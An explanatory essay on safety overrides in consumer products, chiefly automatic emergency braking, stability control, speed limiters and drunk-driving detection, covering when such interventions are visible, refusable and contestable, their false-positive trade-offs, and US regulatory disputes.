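# Safety overrides in consumer products: when they should be visible, refusable and contestable

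## What a safety override is and who is in control

A safety override is an action by a product that blocks, changes or replaces its user's command to prevent harm. New cars can usually perform several, and phones, chatbots and printers also have them. In a typical case, a driver in a car park means to brake but presses the accelerator, with a shop window a few metres ahead. Nissan's *Emergency Assist for Pedal Misapplication* describes how a car can respond. Sonar sensors in the bumpers have already detected the window, so when the driver presses the pedal hard, the car displays an alert, sounds a warning and suppresses the acceleration. If a collision still looks likely, the car brakes.

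Drivers press the wrong pedal often enough that the United Nations (2024) created a separate vehicle regulation, No. 175, for systems that counter the mistake. It took effect in June 2025. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal.

Here the override serves the driver's intention by blocking the driver's command. But the car can sense the pedal and the wall, not the intention, so it will sometimes block a command the driver meant. Honda's *About Low Speed Braking Control*, a manual page for a similar system, gives the example of a car caught between two closed railway crossing gates. The sensors correctly detect an obstacle ahead, but the gate is a much smaller danger than the train. Honda tells owners to press the brake pedal, which cancels the override,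 and then to drive on.

A warning leaves the user's command unchanged, so it is not an override. Nissan's alert and chime don't affect the car's motion, but the cut in power does. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that a warning system only suggests an action, leaving the human to decide and act.

Full automation also falls outside the definition, because the passenger of a self-driving car picks a destination but gives no moment-to-moment commands for the car to set aside. SAE International, the engineering body behind the standard six-level scale of driving automation, uses duration to separate automation from emergency braking and stability control. In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), driving automation performs some or all of the driving "on a sustained basis", while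 emergency braking and stability control provide only "momentary intervention". Limiting overrides to momentary interventions would include those two systems but leave out a speed cap, which acts for as long as the driver keeps asking for more speed. The definition used here therefore covers any case in which the user gave a command and the product did something else for safety's sake, however long the intervention lasts.

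### Two opposite uses of the word

In the literature, "override" can mean that the system overrules the person or that the person overrules the system. De Winter and colleagues write that in time-critical conditions the automation may "override the human". UNECE (the UN's Economic Commission for Europe) provides in UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking in cars and vans, that the driver can at any time "take control and override the system". Opel tells owners of its Vivaro van to press the accelerator firmly "to override the automatic braking". Mazda's *Brake Override System* uses the word in a third sense, for one of the driver's commands overriding another, because the brake takes priority over the accelerator when the driver presses both pedals at once.

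From here on, "override" means the machine overriding the user. When the user cancels an override or switches it off, that is a refusal.

Distinguishing a command from a refusal is useful because pressing the accelerator can be either. In the pedal-error system, a hard press is the command that the car blocks. During ordinary emergency braking, a press on the same pedal is the refusal. Nissan's 2025 manual for the Leaf lists it among the things that end the automatic braking. Honda's crossing-gate driver refuses by pressing the brake, which presumably few people would think to do when they want the car to go.

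### Four overrides in brief

Four systems come up repeatedly, three of them in cars.

- Electronic stability control (ESC) acts when a car starts to skid. Its computer monitors the driver's steering and measures how fast the car is actually rotating, then brakes single wheels to turn the car back and adjusts engine power if necessary. The legal definition in Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), which follows the US standard, requires it to work at all speeds from 20 km/h upwards.
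- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects a likely forward collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. It replaces whatever the driver's foot was commanding, even if that was only to carry on at the same speed. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* advises drivers not to depend on it.
- Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) finds the local speed limit, typically from a map or a camera that reads road signs. Some versions only warn the driver. Others cut engine power to hold the car to the limit, and only these are overrides.
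- A content filter checks what a user types, uploads or requests, or what the product is about to show in return, against a set of rules or a trained classifier. If the check finds a match, the product blocks the material, blurs it or substitutes something else. The user asked for one output and gets another, or none.

Manufacturers can also build in a fixed limit. Since May 2020, no new Volvo can go faster than 180 km/h, however hard the driver presses the accelerator, according to Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020).

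### Visible, refusable, contestable

An override is visible if the user can perceive its action and recognise that the product caused it. It is refusable if the user can cancel it at the time or switch it off beforehand. It is contestable if the user can challenge it afterwards with someone who can correct it. An override can have some of these properties without the others, even in a considerate design.

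Whether a safety override is refusable always depends on the user. Volvo's Care Key is a car key with a speed limit attached, which an owner might give to a teenage son or daughter. Volvo Cars' *Setting the speed limit for Care Key* explains that the driver's display shows a symbol and a message that the limit cannot be exceeded. The driver can therefore see the override but cannot refuse it. Only someone with an administrator profile can set the limit, and removing it requires unlocking the car with an unrestricted key, so the parent can refuse it.

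ESC, by contrast, can be refusable without being visible. Transport Canada's standard allows, but does not require, a lamp that flashes when ESC acts. An "ESC OFF" control is also optional, and the system normally comes back on at the next start. In a car with the control but no flashing lamp, the driver can turn ESC off. When it is on, though, the driver may be unable to tell on a wet bend whether ESC acted or the tyres regained their grip. The standard requires lamps only to show that ESC has malfunctioned or, where there is an off mode, that it is off.

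An override can be contestable without being visible or refusable. Suppose a photo-sharing service hides an uploaded picture from everyone except its owner, without notice and with no setting to prevent it. The owner can still contest this if a friend mentions that the picture is missing and company staff will review it and restore it. A needless jolt from emergency braking is visible and refusable, because the driver feels it and can cancel it, but it is usually not contestable because nobody will rule on it afterwards.

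This independence is limited, though, because a right to contest an override is of little practical use to a user who never learns that it happened.

| Override | Who it protects | Time to react | Can the user perceive it? | Can the user refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC | Occupants, and others nearby | Fractions of a second | Not always; a flashing lamp is optional | Only beforehand, if there is an off control |
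| AEB | Occupants and whoever is in front | About a second | Yes: warning, then braking | Yes, by steering or accelerating |
| ISA that limits speed | Occupants and other road users | Seconds or longer | Usually | Depends on the version |
| Content filter | The user, a third party or the public | No physical deadline | Only if the product shows a notice | Varies; often not at the time |
| Fixed top-speed cap | Occupants and other road users | Set at the factory | Yes, on reaching the cap | No |

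Arguments about consent often depend on the time column. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) recommends that automation should not act without human consent, except where inaction would get the human hurt. Its examples are a driver having a heart attack and a driver who fails to react to other vehicles. That exception clearly covers ESC and AEB, since there is no time to ask a driver's permission during a skid.

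A speed cap or a content filter needs a justification other than urgency, because the manufacturer had plenty of time to ask the user and chose not to. Volvo Cars justifies its cap by arguing that above certain speeds, in-car safety technology and good road design no longer prevent severe injuries, and that people poorly understand the dangers of speeding. The company also acknowledges that observers questioned whether car makers have any right to impose such limits. Protecting other people is probably a stronger justification than protecting the driver, because a driver who waives the protection also waives it for everyone else on the road.

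### Sharing control and trading it

Research on human–machine interaction typically describes who is acting by the standard distinction between shared and traded control, which De Winter and colleagues take from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. For example, a driver shares control with a lane-keeping system that applies a steady, gentle torque to the steering wheel while the driver also steers. Control is traded with adaptive cruise control, which takes over the pedals until the driver takes them back.

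Lu and colleagues draw the same distinction as a circuit in which steering and speed each have one switch for the driver and one for the automation. In traded control, exactly one switch of each pair is on. In shared control, both switches of at least one pair are on, and each input has a weight. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is an unusual kind of traded control because the automation flips the switches itself, whereas with cruise control the driver chooses to hand over.

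Stability control is harder to classify. It acts on the brakes and engine while the driver is also using them, so by the 1978 wording it looks like sharing. Later researchers narrowed the term. De Winter and colleagues, and Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, count control as shared only if either party could do the task alone. This excludes ESC, because no driver can brake four wheels separately. The narrower definition makes sense for people designing steering assistance, but the older one seems more useful for deciding who is in control of a skidding car, because the driver is still steering throughout. The Canadian standard tests whether the car still responds to that steering. In a prescribed swerve, the car must stop rotating soon after the steering input ends. During the sharper swerves, a car of up to 3.5 tonnes must also move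 at least 1.83 metres sideways within 1.07 seconds of the driver starting to steer, so an ESC system that kept the car stable by ignoring the steering wheel would fail. The system may override the driver's use of the accelerator and brakes, provided the car still goes where the driver steers.

Content filters fit neither category well. The user finishes a command, the filter checks it, and the product either carries it out or does not. This involves no joint effort or handover, which is one reason to be careful when applying results about steering wheels to chatbots.

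Neither label also determines who wins a disagreement. Marcano and colleagues point out that a driver whose steering wheel is mechanically connected to the wheels has the final authority if they apply enough force. If the connection is electronic, the designers can give final authority to the automation.

### Nominal control

Officially, the driver is still driving during an override. SAE International assigns roles by what the design expects of each party, regardless of what they actually do. It holds that electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking leave the driver's role unchanged because they act so briefly. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on SAE's levels, gives motorists the general rule: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with both feet off the pedals. Honda's warning about low-speed braking ends with "Driver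 remains responsible for safely operating the vehicle."

Lu and colleagues get a different answer because they ask what the driver and the automation are doing at a given moment, rather than what they should be doing. They classify each transfer of control by who starts it and who has control afterwards. In emergency braking, the automation starts the transfer and has control afterwards. They add that whoever is in control is responsible for driving safely, which would make the car responsible during the same seconds in which SAE and Honda hold the driver responsible.

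A user has nominal control when they are treated as being in charge but the product can set their commands aside. Road traffic law contains a version of this. The GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* page records the treaty's requirement that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle", and the later discussion about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with it. An amendment took effect in March 2016. It permits technologies that transfer driving tasks to the vehicle if they meet UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. Either condition is enough, so a system that meets the regulations does not also need an off switch to satisfy the treaty. A driver can therefore count as able to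 control the car without being able to refuse everything it does.

One reply is that people have more than nominal control wherever refusal works, and UNECE's braking rule does let the driver cancel at any time. How useful this is depends on the time available. The driver at the railway crossing has some seconds to work out what is happening and press the brake. AEB may engage only when a collision is, for example, 0.8 seconds away, a figure Abbink gives in the debate with de Winter. Most drivers need longer than that to respond to something unexpected, so few could cancel in time. Drivers cannot refuse Volvo's fixed cap at all, but they at least know about it in advance and can plan their overtaking around it.

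Abbink also calls it "moral scapegoating" to hold drivers legally responsible when automation fails. He cites a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues in which people read about a crash that an attentive driver could in principle have prevented after the automation suddenly failed. They blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator. People might judge differently if the car had instead caused the crash by braking against its driver's command.

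## How a product decides to intervene, and how often it is wrong

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the easiest override to examine, because its decision is mostly arithmetic on distances and speeds and the US test procedure is public. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes AEB compulsory on future cars and light trucks. It defines an AEB system as one that warns the driver, applies the brakes, and adds force when the driver brakes too gently. The added force is also an override, though many drivers probably mistake it for their own braking.

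### From sensor to brake

The system first detects objects ahead and measures their distance and speed, usually with a camera, a radar or both.

The system then has to work out which of those objects are in the car's path. This is simple on a straight road, but on a bend, a car parked on the outside of the curve can be directly ahead without being on the driver's route. Systems generally predict the path from the car's current steering and rate of turn, so they can't account for a turn the driver has planned but not begun. Many false interventions (those with no danger present) probably come from errors at this step.

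For an object in the path, the system estimates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The American standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, uses the same quantity in its track tests. The test car must hold a steady speed from the point where a collision is 5.0 seconds away. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second) towards a stopped car, that point is 5.0 × 22.2 = 111 metres from the stopped car. If the car in front is moving at 20 km/h, the closing speed falls to 60 km/h and the distance to 83 metres.

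Time to collision is a poor guide when one car follows another at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap. The standard therefore gives the starting gap in metres for its test with a braking car in front, from 12 to 40 metres at 50 or 80 km/h. If the gap is 12 metres and the car in front brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, a follower who did nothing would hit the car in front within about three seconds. To handle this case well, a system has to account for the other car's deceleration as well as its speed.

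The system warns the driver before it brakes. How long it can wait before braking depends on the car's speed. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so to avoid a stationary obstacle it must start braking while the time to collision is still at least *v*/2*a*. For braking at 0.9 *g*, which is near the limit on a dry road, this is 1.3 seconds at 80 km/h and 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The 0.8 seconds that Abbink gave as an example would be just enough to stop a car travelling at 50 km/h. A car travelling at 80 km/h would still hit the obstacle at nearly 50 km/h.

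With 1.3 seconds left, however, the driver may still be able to swerve clear. In the swerve that Canada's stability-control standard prescribes, a car moves sideways by about its own width in roughly a second. A driver who is about to overtake can look the same to the sensors as one who is reading a text message. If the system brakes early enough to stop in time, it will sometimes brake for drivers who would have avoided the crash themselves, but if it waits until they no longer can, it can only make the crash less severe. This conflict gets worse at higher speeds, because the time needed for braking grows in proportion to speed while the time needed for a swerve hardly changes.

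### How sure is sure enough?

Since the system can't be certain, its designers have to choose how probable a danger must be before it acts. Call that probability *p*. Let *B* be the harm that braking avoids if the danger is real, and *C* the harm that braking causes if it is not. Braking gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

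If a justified intervention avoids 100 units of harm and a false one causes 1, the system should intervene when the probability of danger is above 1/101, or about 1%. A system with this threshold will brake even when there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong. Many of its interventions will come at a much higher probability of danger, such as when a stationary lorry is dead ahead, so the share of all interventions that are false may be well below 98%. But about 99 in 100 of those that only just pass the threshold are unnecessary, and given these harms the designers were right to allow them. Better sensors can reduce both false interventions and missed dangers, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

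*C* also varies. A needless warning causes a moment's irritation, which is why systems can warn at a lower probability than they require for braking. Needless hard braking does little harm on an empty road but could do a great deal with a lorry close behind. False alarms can also do harm later, because drivers who have had several may stop trusting the system, or switch it off where they can. The same formula applies to a speed limiter that misreads a road sign or a filter that blocks a harmless photograph, with very different values of *B* and *C*.

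Manufacturers might well choose a higher threshold than the formula gives, because owners blame the car when it brakes unnecessarily, but people tend to blame the driver when it fails to brake, as participants did in the 2022 study that Abbink cites. The formula also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. In pedestrian braking, most of *B* goes to the pedestrian and all of *C* to the people in the car and behind it.

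### What AEB prevents

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cites two estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. In 2020, the institute estimated that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes. In 2022, it estimated that AEB with pedestrian detection cuts crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27%. Both estimates describe systems from several years ago.

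Halving crashes does not halve deaths. In 2019, nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States killed 1,798 people, or about one per 1,200 crashes. The vast majority of deaths and injuries occurred above 40 km/h, but the voluntary 2016 commitment by 20 manufacturers that put AEB into most American cars covered only lower speeds. By 2022, about 90% of new light vehicles had some form of AEB, but only about 65% met the somewhat tougher tests in the government's consumer rating programme.

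Pedestrian crashes are rarer and much deadlier. In 2019 they killed 6,272 people and injured 76,000, or roughly one death for every twelve injuries. More than three quarters of the deaths happened in the dark, when cameras work least well. Under the threshold formula, these figures suggest that a car should brake more readily for a pedestrian than for another car. A *B* of 100 is probably too high for a typical low-speed rear-end collision and too low for a pedestrian in the road.

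NHTSA estimated that its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The estimate covers only the new requirements, which mostly improve a system that new cars already have, so AEB as a whole presumably prevents more deaths and injuries.

### How often cars brake for nothing

There seems to be no good public figure for how often AEB brakes without need, but possible rates can be compared with the rate of rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States. With 2.2 million rear-end crashes a year, that is one crash per 103,000 trips. If every car had AEB and braked falsely once in 100,000 trips, there would be about as many false interventions as there were rear-end crashes. If AEB prevented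 half of those crashes, there would be about two false interventions for each crash prevented. At that rate, someone who makes three trips a day would experience one false intervention in about 90 years. If they experienced one per decade, which most drivers would probably still tolerate, there would be almost 20 for each crash prevented.

Even that might be worthwhile, since many false interventions are mild. It depends on how hard the car brakes and what is behind it, and complaints are a poor way to find out. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), on the car site The Drive, links to the site's earlier stories about hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners who complained that their cars braked for no reason, and about a judge who let a class action over Nissan's emergency braking go ahead. The complaints are good evidence that false braking happens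 and frightens people. They don't show how often it happens, because most drivers never file a complaint and some who do were in more danger than they realised.

The regulator is short of data too. In November 2026, two and a half years after issuing the rule, NHTSA asked the public and the industry for performance data on false-positive braking and on the safety risks of unexpected braking (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). One remedy would be for cars to record each intervention. The 2024 rule discusses data storage as an alternative to testing for false braking, but the adopted standard does not require it and relies on track tests.

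### What the American tests cover

Standard No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking to work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when the obstacle is a vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when it is a pedestrian. The track tests cover part of these ranges.

| Situation | Speed of the test car | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
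| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Car ahead braking at 0.3–0.5 *g* | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h, partly in the dark | No contact |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h, daylight | No contact |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h, daylight and dark | No contact |
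| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h, daylight and dark | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h, daylight | Less than 0.25 *g* of extra braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h, daylight | Less than 0.25 *g* of extra braking |

In the runs where the driver also brakes, the test equipment presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough for a deceleration of only 0.4 *g*, and the system has to supply the rest of the braking. In every test that the car must complete without contact, the accelerator is released within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on, so these tests never cover a driver who keeps pressing it.

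Only the steel plate test and the gap test check for false braking. The first uses a plate like those road crews lay over trenches, measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. A car can drive over it safely, but a metal sheet that large can return a strong radar echo. In the gap test, the test car drives between two cars standing side by side, with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels. An ordinary car has somewhat more than a metre to spare on each side, so a system that predicts the car's path badly may brake.

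Both tests limit the deceleration that the system adds to the driver's own braking. A car that slows by 0.25 *g* loses nearly 9 km/h every second. Passengers would certainly feel braking just below that level, but an attentive driver behind could normally cope with it. The standard therefore prohibits needless emergency stops but allows gentler needless braking, which is sensible if the harm from a false intervention rises steeply with its force.

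Still, two situations at one speed are a small sample of the harmless situations a car meets. The general test conditions exclude rain, fog, low sun ahead, bridges and overhead signs. Unless a test calls for one, they also exclude any vehicle or object within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. These exclusions make the tests repeatable, as American law requires, but they also remove much of the clutter that could set off a false intervention. No practical number of runs could establish how rare false braking is, either. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so demonstrating fewer than one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs. The tests can catch a badly designed system, but they don't show whether a buyer should expect false braking once in a lifetime or once a year. The buyer has some reason to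 care about the difference because the standard also rules out an ordinary off switch.

### The proposed delay

Manufacturers must meet NHTSA's automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard from September 2029, and small manufacturers from 2030. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving these dates to September 2031 and 2032. Its press release describes the deadline as extended, but the change is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add a procedure for checking that cars detect their own AEB faults.

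The agency's main reason is that current cars aren't good enough. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency was more optimistic in 2024, when it wrote that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 could repeatedly avoid both the test vehicle and the pedestrian dummy, even above the speeds in its existing procedures. Both statements can be true, because many cars can pass some of the tests without every new model passing all of them.

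Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, points out that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It is also baffled that the same government department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking too. The comparison with self-driving cars seems weak, because they usually carry many more sensors than a family car. The 90% figure is weak evidence too, because the dispute is about how well AEB performs, not whether cars have it.

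Waiting two years will lead to more deaths, but doubling the figure of 362 lives a year is too simple a way to count them. The toll during the delay would be lower than that, because some manufacturers will meet the standard early and new cars replace old ones slowly. But cars from two extra model years could be sold without having to pass the tests, and many of them will still be on the road in the 2040s.

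The better argument for delay may be that the standard could cause more false braking, which the agency raises only in a request for data. A manufacturer whose sensors struggle at 80 km/h can improve its chances of passing the no-contact tests by making the car brake earlier and on weaker evidence. The car would then brake unnecessarily more often in traffic, and the steel plate and gap tests would miss most of these errors. If the data show that this is happening, two more years to develop better sensors could be worthwhile. Otherwise, the case for delay is mostly that the standard is difficult to meet, though it was partly intended to be difficult.

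### Detecting impaired drivers

AEB responds to something that sensors can measure directly, but in 2021 Congress ordered a much harder override. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, often called the HALT Drunk Driving Act, requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system may judge impairment from how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that the occupants don't have to do anything for it to work.

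Because nearly all drivers are sober, even a very accurate impairment detector can often be wrong when it keeps a car from starting. If 1,000 of a million trips have an impaired driver, and the detector is right 99.9% of the time about both groups, it stops 999 of the impaired drivers and misses one. It also wrongly stops 0.1% of the 999,000 sober drivers, or another 999, so half of the drivers it stops are sober.

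The real proportion of trips with an impaired driver appears to be lower still. NHTSA cites 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020 and the 227 billion annual trips. If each episode is one trip, 559 trips in a million involve an impaired driver. The table shows how detectors of varying accuracy would perform at that rate.

| Accuracy for both groups | Impaired drivers stopped, per million trips | Sober drivers stopped, per million trips | Share of stopped drivers who are sober |
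|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 558 | 999 | 64% |
| 99% | 553 | 9,994 | 95% |
| 95% | 531 | 49,972 | 99% |

NHTSA's report to Congress estimates that a 99.9% accurate system would make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. The report does not show its calculation, and the estimate looks too low, because an error on one trip in a thousand, over 227 billion trips, comes to 227 million errors. A person who makes three trips a day would be wrongly stopped about once a year. The agency has not decided what accuracy it will require, but it knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9%.

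A detector that makes many false stops can still be worthwhile, because the threshold also depends on the cost of each error. NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion for 2023, which is roughly $1,300 for each of the 127 million impaired trips. With a 99.9% accurate detector, stopping cars would be worthwhile as long as a false stop cost the sober driver less than about $730. At 99% accuracy the break-even cost drops to about $70, and at 95% to $14. These figures are crude because they mix different years, leave out injuries, and assume that a stopped drunk driver stays off the road. But they suggest that 99.9% might be good enough on average, while 95% almost certainly isn't, because $14 barely pays for a short taxi ride.

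Average error rates can obscure the false stops that people worry about most. A false stop outside a restaurant is a nuisance, but one on a remote road in winter, or when the driver is fleeing an attacker, could be deadly. NHTSA considers that preventing a car from moving off is likely to be effective, but that stopping one in its lane mid-journey could have "significant unintended consequences". Even if the detector and its error rate are the same in both situations, a false intervention is far more dangerous in moving traffic, so the system should need much stronger evidence before it acts there.

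Errors would also be spread unevenly among sober drivers, although the table assumes an even spread. According to NHTSA, the main problem is around the legal limit, where a sensor has to distinguish a driver just below 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood from one just above it. A breath or touch sensor would therefore make many of its mistakes with people who had been drinking but were under the limit. A camera that looks for drowsy eyes or drifting in the lane might instead stop someone who is tired or ill.

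Neither kind of detector is ready. Since 2008, NHTSA and a car-industry coalition have been developing breath and touch sensors through the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety programme. Several states are testing the breath sensors in official vehicles, but drivers still have to blow toward them. No production car can passively measure whether its driver is over the limit. Most camera systems on the market are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. NHTSA also needs a test that manufacturers can repeat, and has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

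The ignition interlock, an older device that makes the driver blow into a tube before the car will start, avoids much of the base-rate problem because states require it mainly of people with drink-driving convictions. If one in 20 of their trips would otherwise be impaired, the same 99.9% accuracy would mean that about 98% of the drivers it stopped were drunk. *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, argues more generally that simple measures are often more cost-effective than unproven technology. However, interlocks do nothing about people whom the police have not yet caught.

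### The "kill switch" dispute

Opponents call the required technology a kill switch. One of the two claims behind that name is that the government will be able to turn off people's cars remotely. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) says this is untrue. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) also rejects the claim, saying that the law authorises no remote shutdown, no location tracking and no access to driving data for the government or anyone else.

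The other claim is that a car should not test its owner on every trip and block the trip if the owner fails. Denying that the car can be controlled remotely does not answer this. *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Moran, 2026) quotes Representative Michael Cloud, who objects to a system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect". His language is heated, but he is partly right, since the detector would check about 1,800 trips for each impaired one. In an earlier statement, MADD (2026) said that the law affects only people who choose to drive while drunk or high, but that could be true only if the detector never made a mistake.

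Supporters have a strong case on the scale of the harm. Crashes involving a driver over the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US road deaths. MADD cites an IIHS estimate that alcohol detectors in cars would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. That is about four fifths of those deaths, so the estimate holds only if nearly every car has a detector and the detectors rarely miss a driver over the limit.

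Congress has considered both repealing the requirement for driver impairment sensors and cutting off its funding. A repeal bill, H.R. 1137, had industry support when a House panel considered it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Door Safety, Auto Kill Switch Tech on Tap at House Hearing* (2026). Later that month, the full House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off the funding, according to House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In February, Associated Press' *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* reported that the repeal bill was still waiting for a committee vote.

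The opponents did better in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment, by Cloud and two colleagues, that denies funds for the rule and provides only that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then voted 34 to 27 for the spending bill containing the amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). These committee votes did not change the law, and in July McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reported that Representative Scott Perry was still pushing for full repeal on grounds of privacy and cost.

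NHTSA has not yet issued a rule. The law set a deadline of November 2024 and allows an extension of up to three years. The agency asked for public comment in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct responses, but its February 2026 report gives no date for a proposal. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, noted in late October that the agency had still not formally proposed a rule.

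## How the machine's action is combined with the driver's

When a car's computer detects a danger, it has to turn two commands, its own and the driver's, into one. Engineers have four main ways of doing this. The car can follow the computer's command and ignore the driver's, average the two, let a motor push on the steering wheel while the driver pushes back, or change the driver's command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe. Two cars with the same sensors and threshold for acting can therefore feel different to drive, and they fail in different ways.

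### Switching at the last moment

The simplest method is to follow the driver's commands until the last moment a crash can be avoided, and then to follow only the machine's. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) comes close to this. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version for a car-racing simulator. Its safety margin is the distance from the car to the edge of the track or to the nearest rival, whichever is smaller. The margin turns negative when the car leaves the track or hits the rival. The value of a situation, *V*, is the smallest margin the car would have from now on if a perfect driver took over at once. While *V* is above zero, a perfect driver could still keep the car on the track and clear of rivals, so the machine does nothing. When *V* reaches zero, the machine replaces the driver's steering, acceleration and braking with those of a fallback program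 designed only for safety.

The driver feels no intervention until the computer takes over completely. This leaves the driver as much freedom as possible beforehand, but the switch happens regardless of what the driver is doing. Someone who is already braking hard and steering the right way is overridden just like someone who is asleep. Waiting until *V* is zero also leaves no safety margin, so if the road is more slippery than the computer estimates, even a perfect fallback starts too late.

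Control is harder to switch from the driver to the machine for steering than for braking. A driver's foot cannot hold the brakes off, but a motor that swerves the car has to turn a steering wheel that the driver may be gripping. Engineers can keep the driver from resisting the motor by disconnecting the steering wheel from the tyres during the swerve, but then the driver cannot correct a swerve in the wrong direction.

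### Weighted blending

A car can also average the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *a*)·*u*_human + *a*·*u*_machine

Here *u* is the command the car carries out, and *a* is the machine's weight, between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0 the driver has full control, and with *a* = 1 the machine does. Switching at the last moment is the special case in which *a* jumps from 0 to 1.

Marcano and colleagues explain that this formula suits steering with an electronic link, where a computer can receive one angle from the driver and send another to the wheels. In a conventional car, the driver and the motor turn the same shaft, so there aren't two angles to average. Designers can make the weight depend on the time to collision, the time until the car leaves its lane, or the driver's state.

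When the machine's commands are blended with the driver's, the driver feels the car doing somewhat more or less than they asked. If the driver brakes at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the machine's command is 0 with a weight of 0.3, the car brakes at 0.35. The driver will probably press harder to compensate, possibly without knowing why the car braked less. The driver cannot feel the machine's command through the steering wheel unless the designers add a force to it, which Marcano and colleagues consider essential.

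Blending fails most clearly when there are two good ways to avoid an obstacle. Suppose a branch is in the road, and the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid it while the machine steers 10 degrees right. With equal weights, the car goes straight into the branch. A fixed weight is also a poor safeguard in simpler cases. If only full braking will prevent a crash and the driver isn't braking, a machine with a weight of 0.3 supplies just 30% of the braking needed. A higher weight would help in an emergency but would give the driver less control the rest of the time.

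One compromise is to reduce the weight given to the machine's action when the person acts. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people used a joystick to guide a walking robot past obstacles. The machine's weight was 0.3, dropping to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators had less work, but the trials showed no statistically significant gain in safety. The rule protects well against the machine's mistakes, but it gives the machine the least influence when a person is actively steering towards an obstacle.

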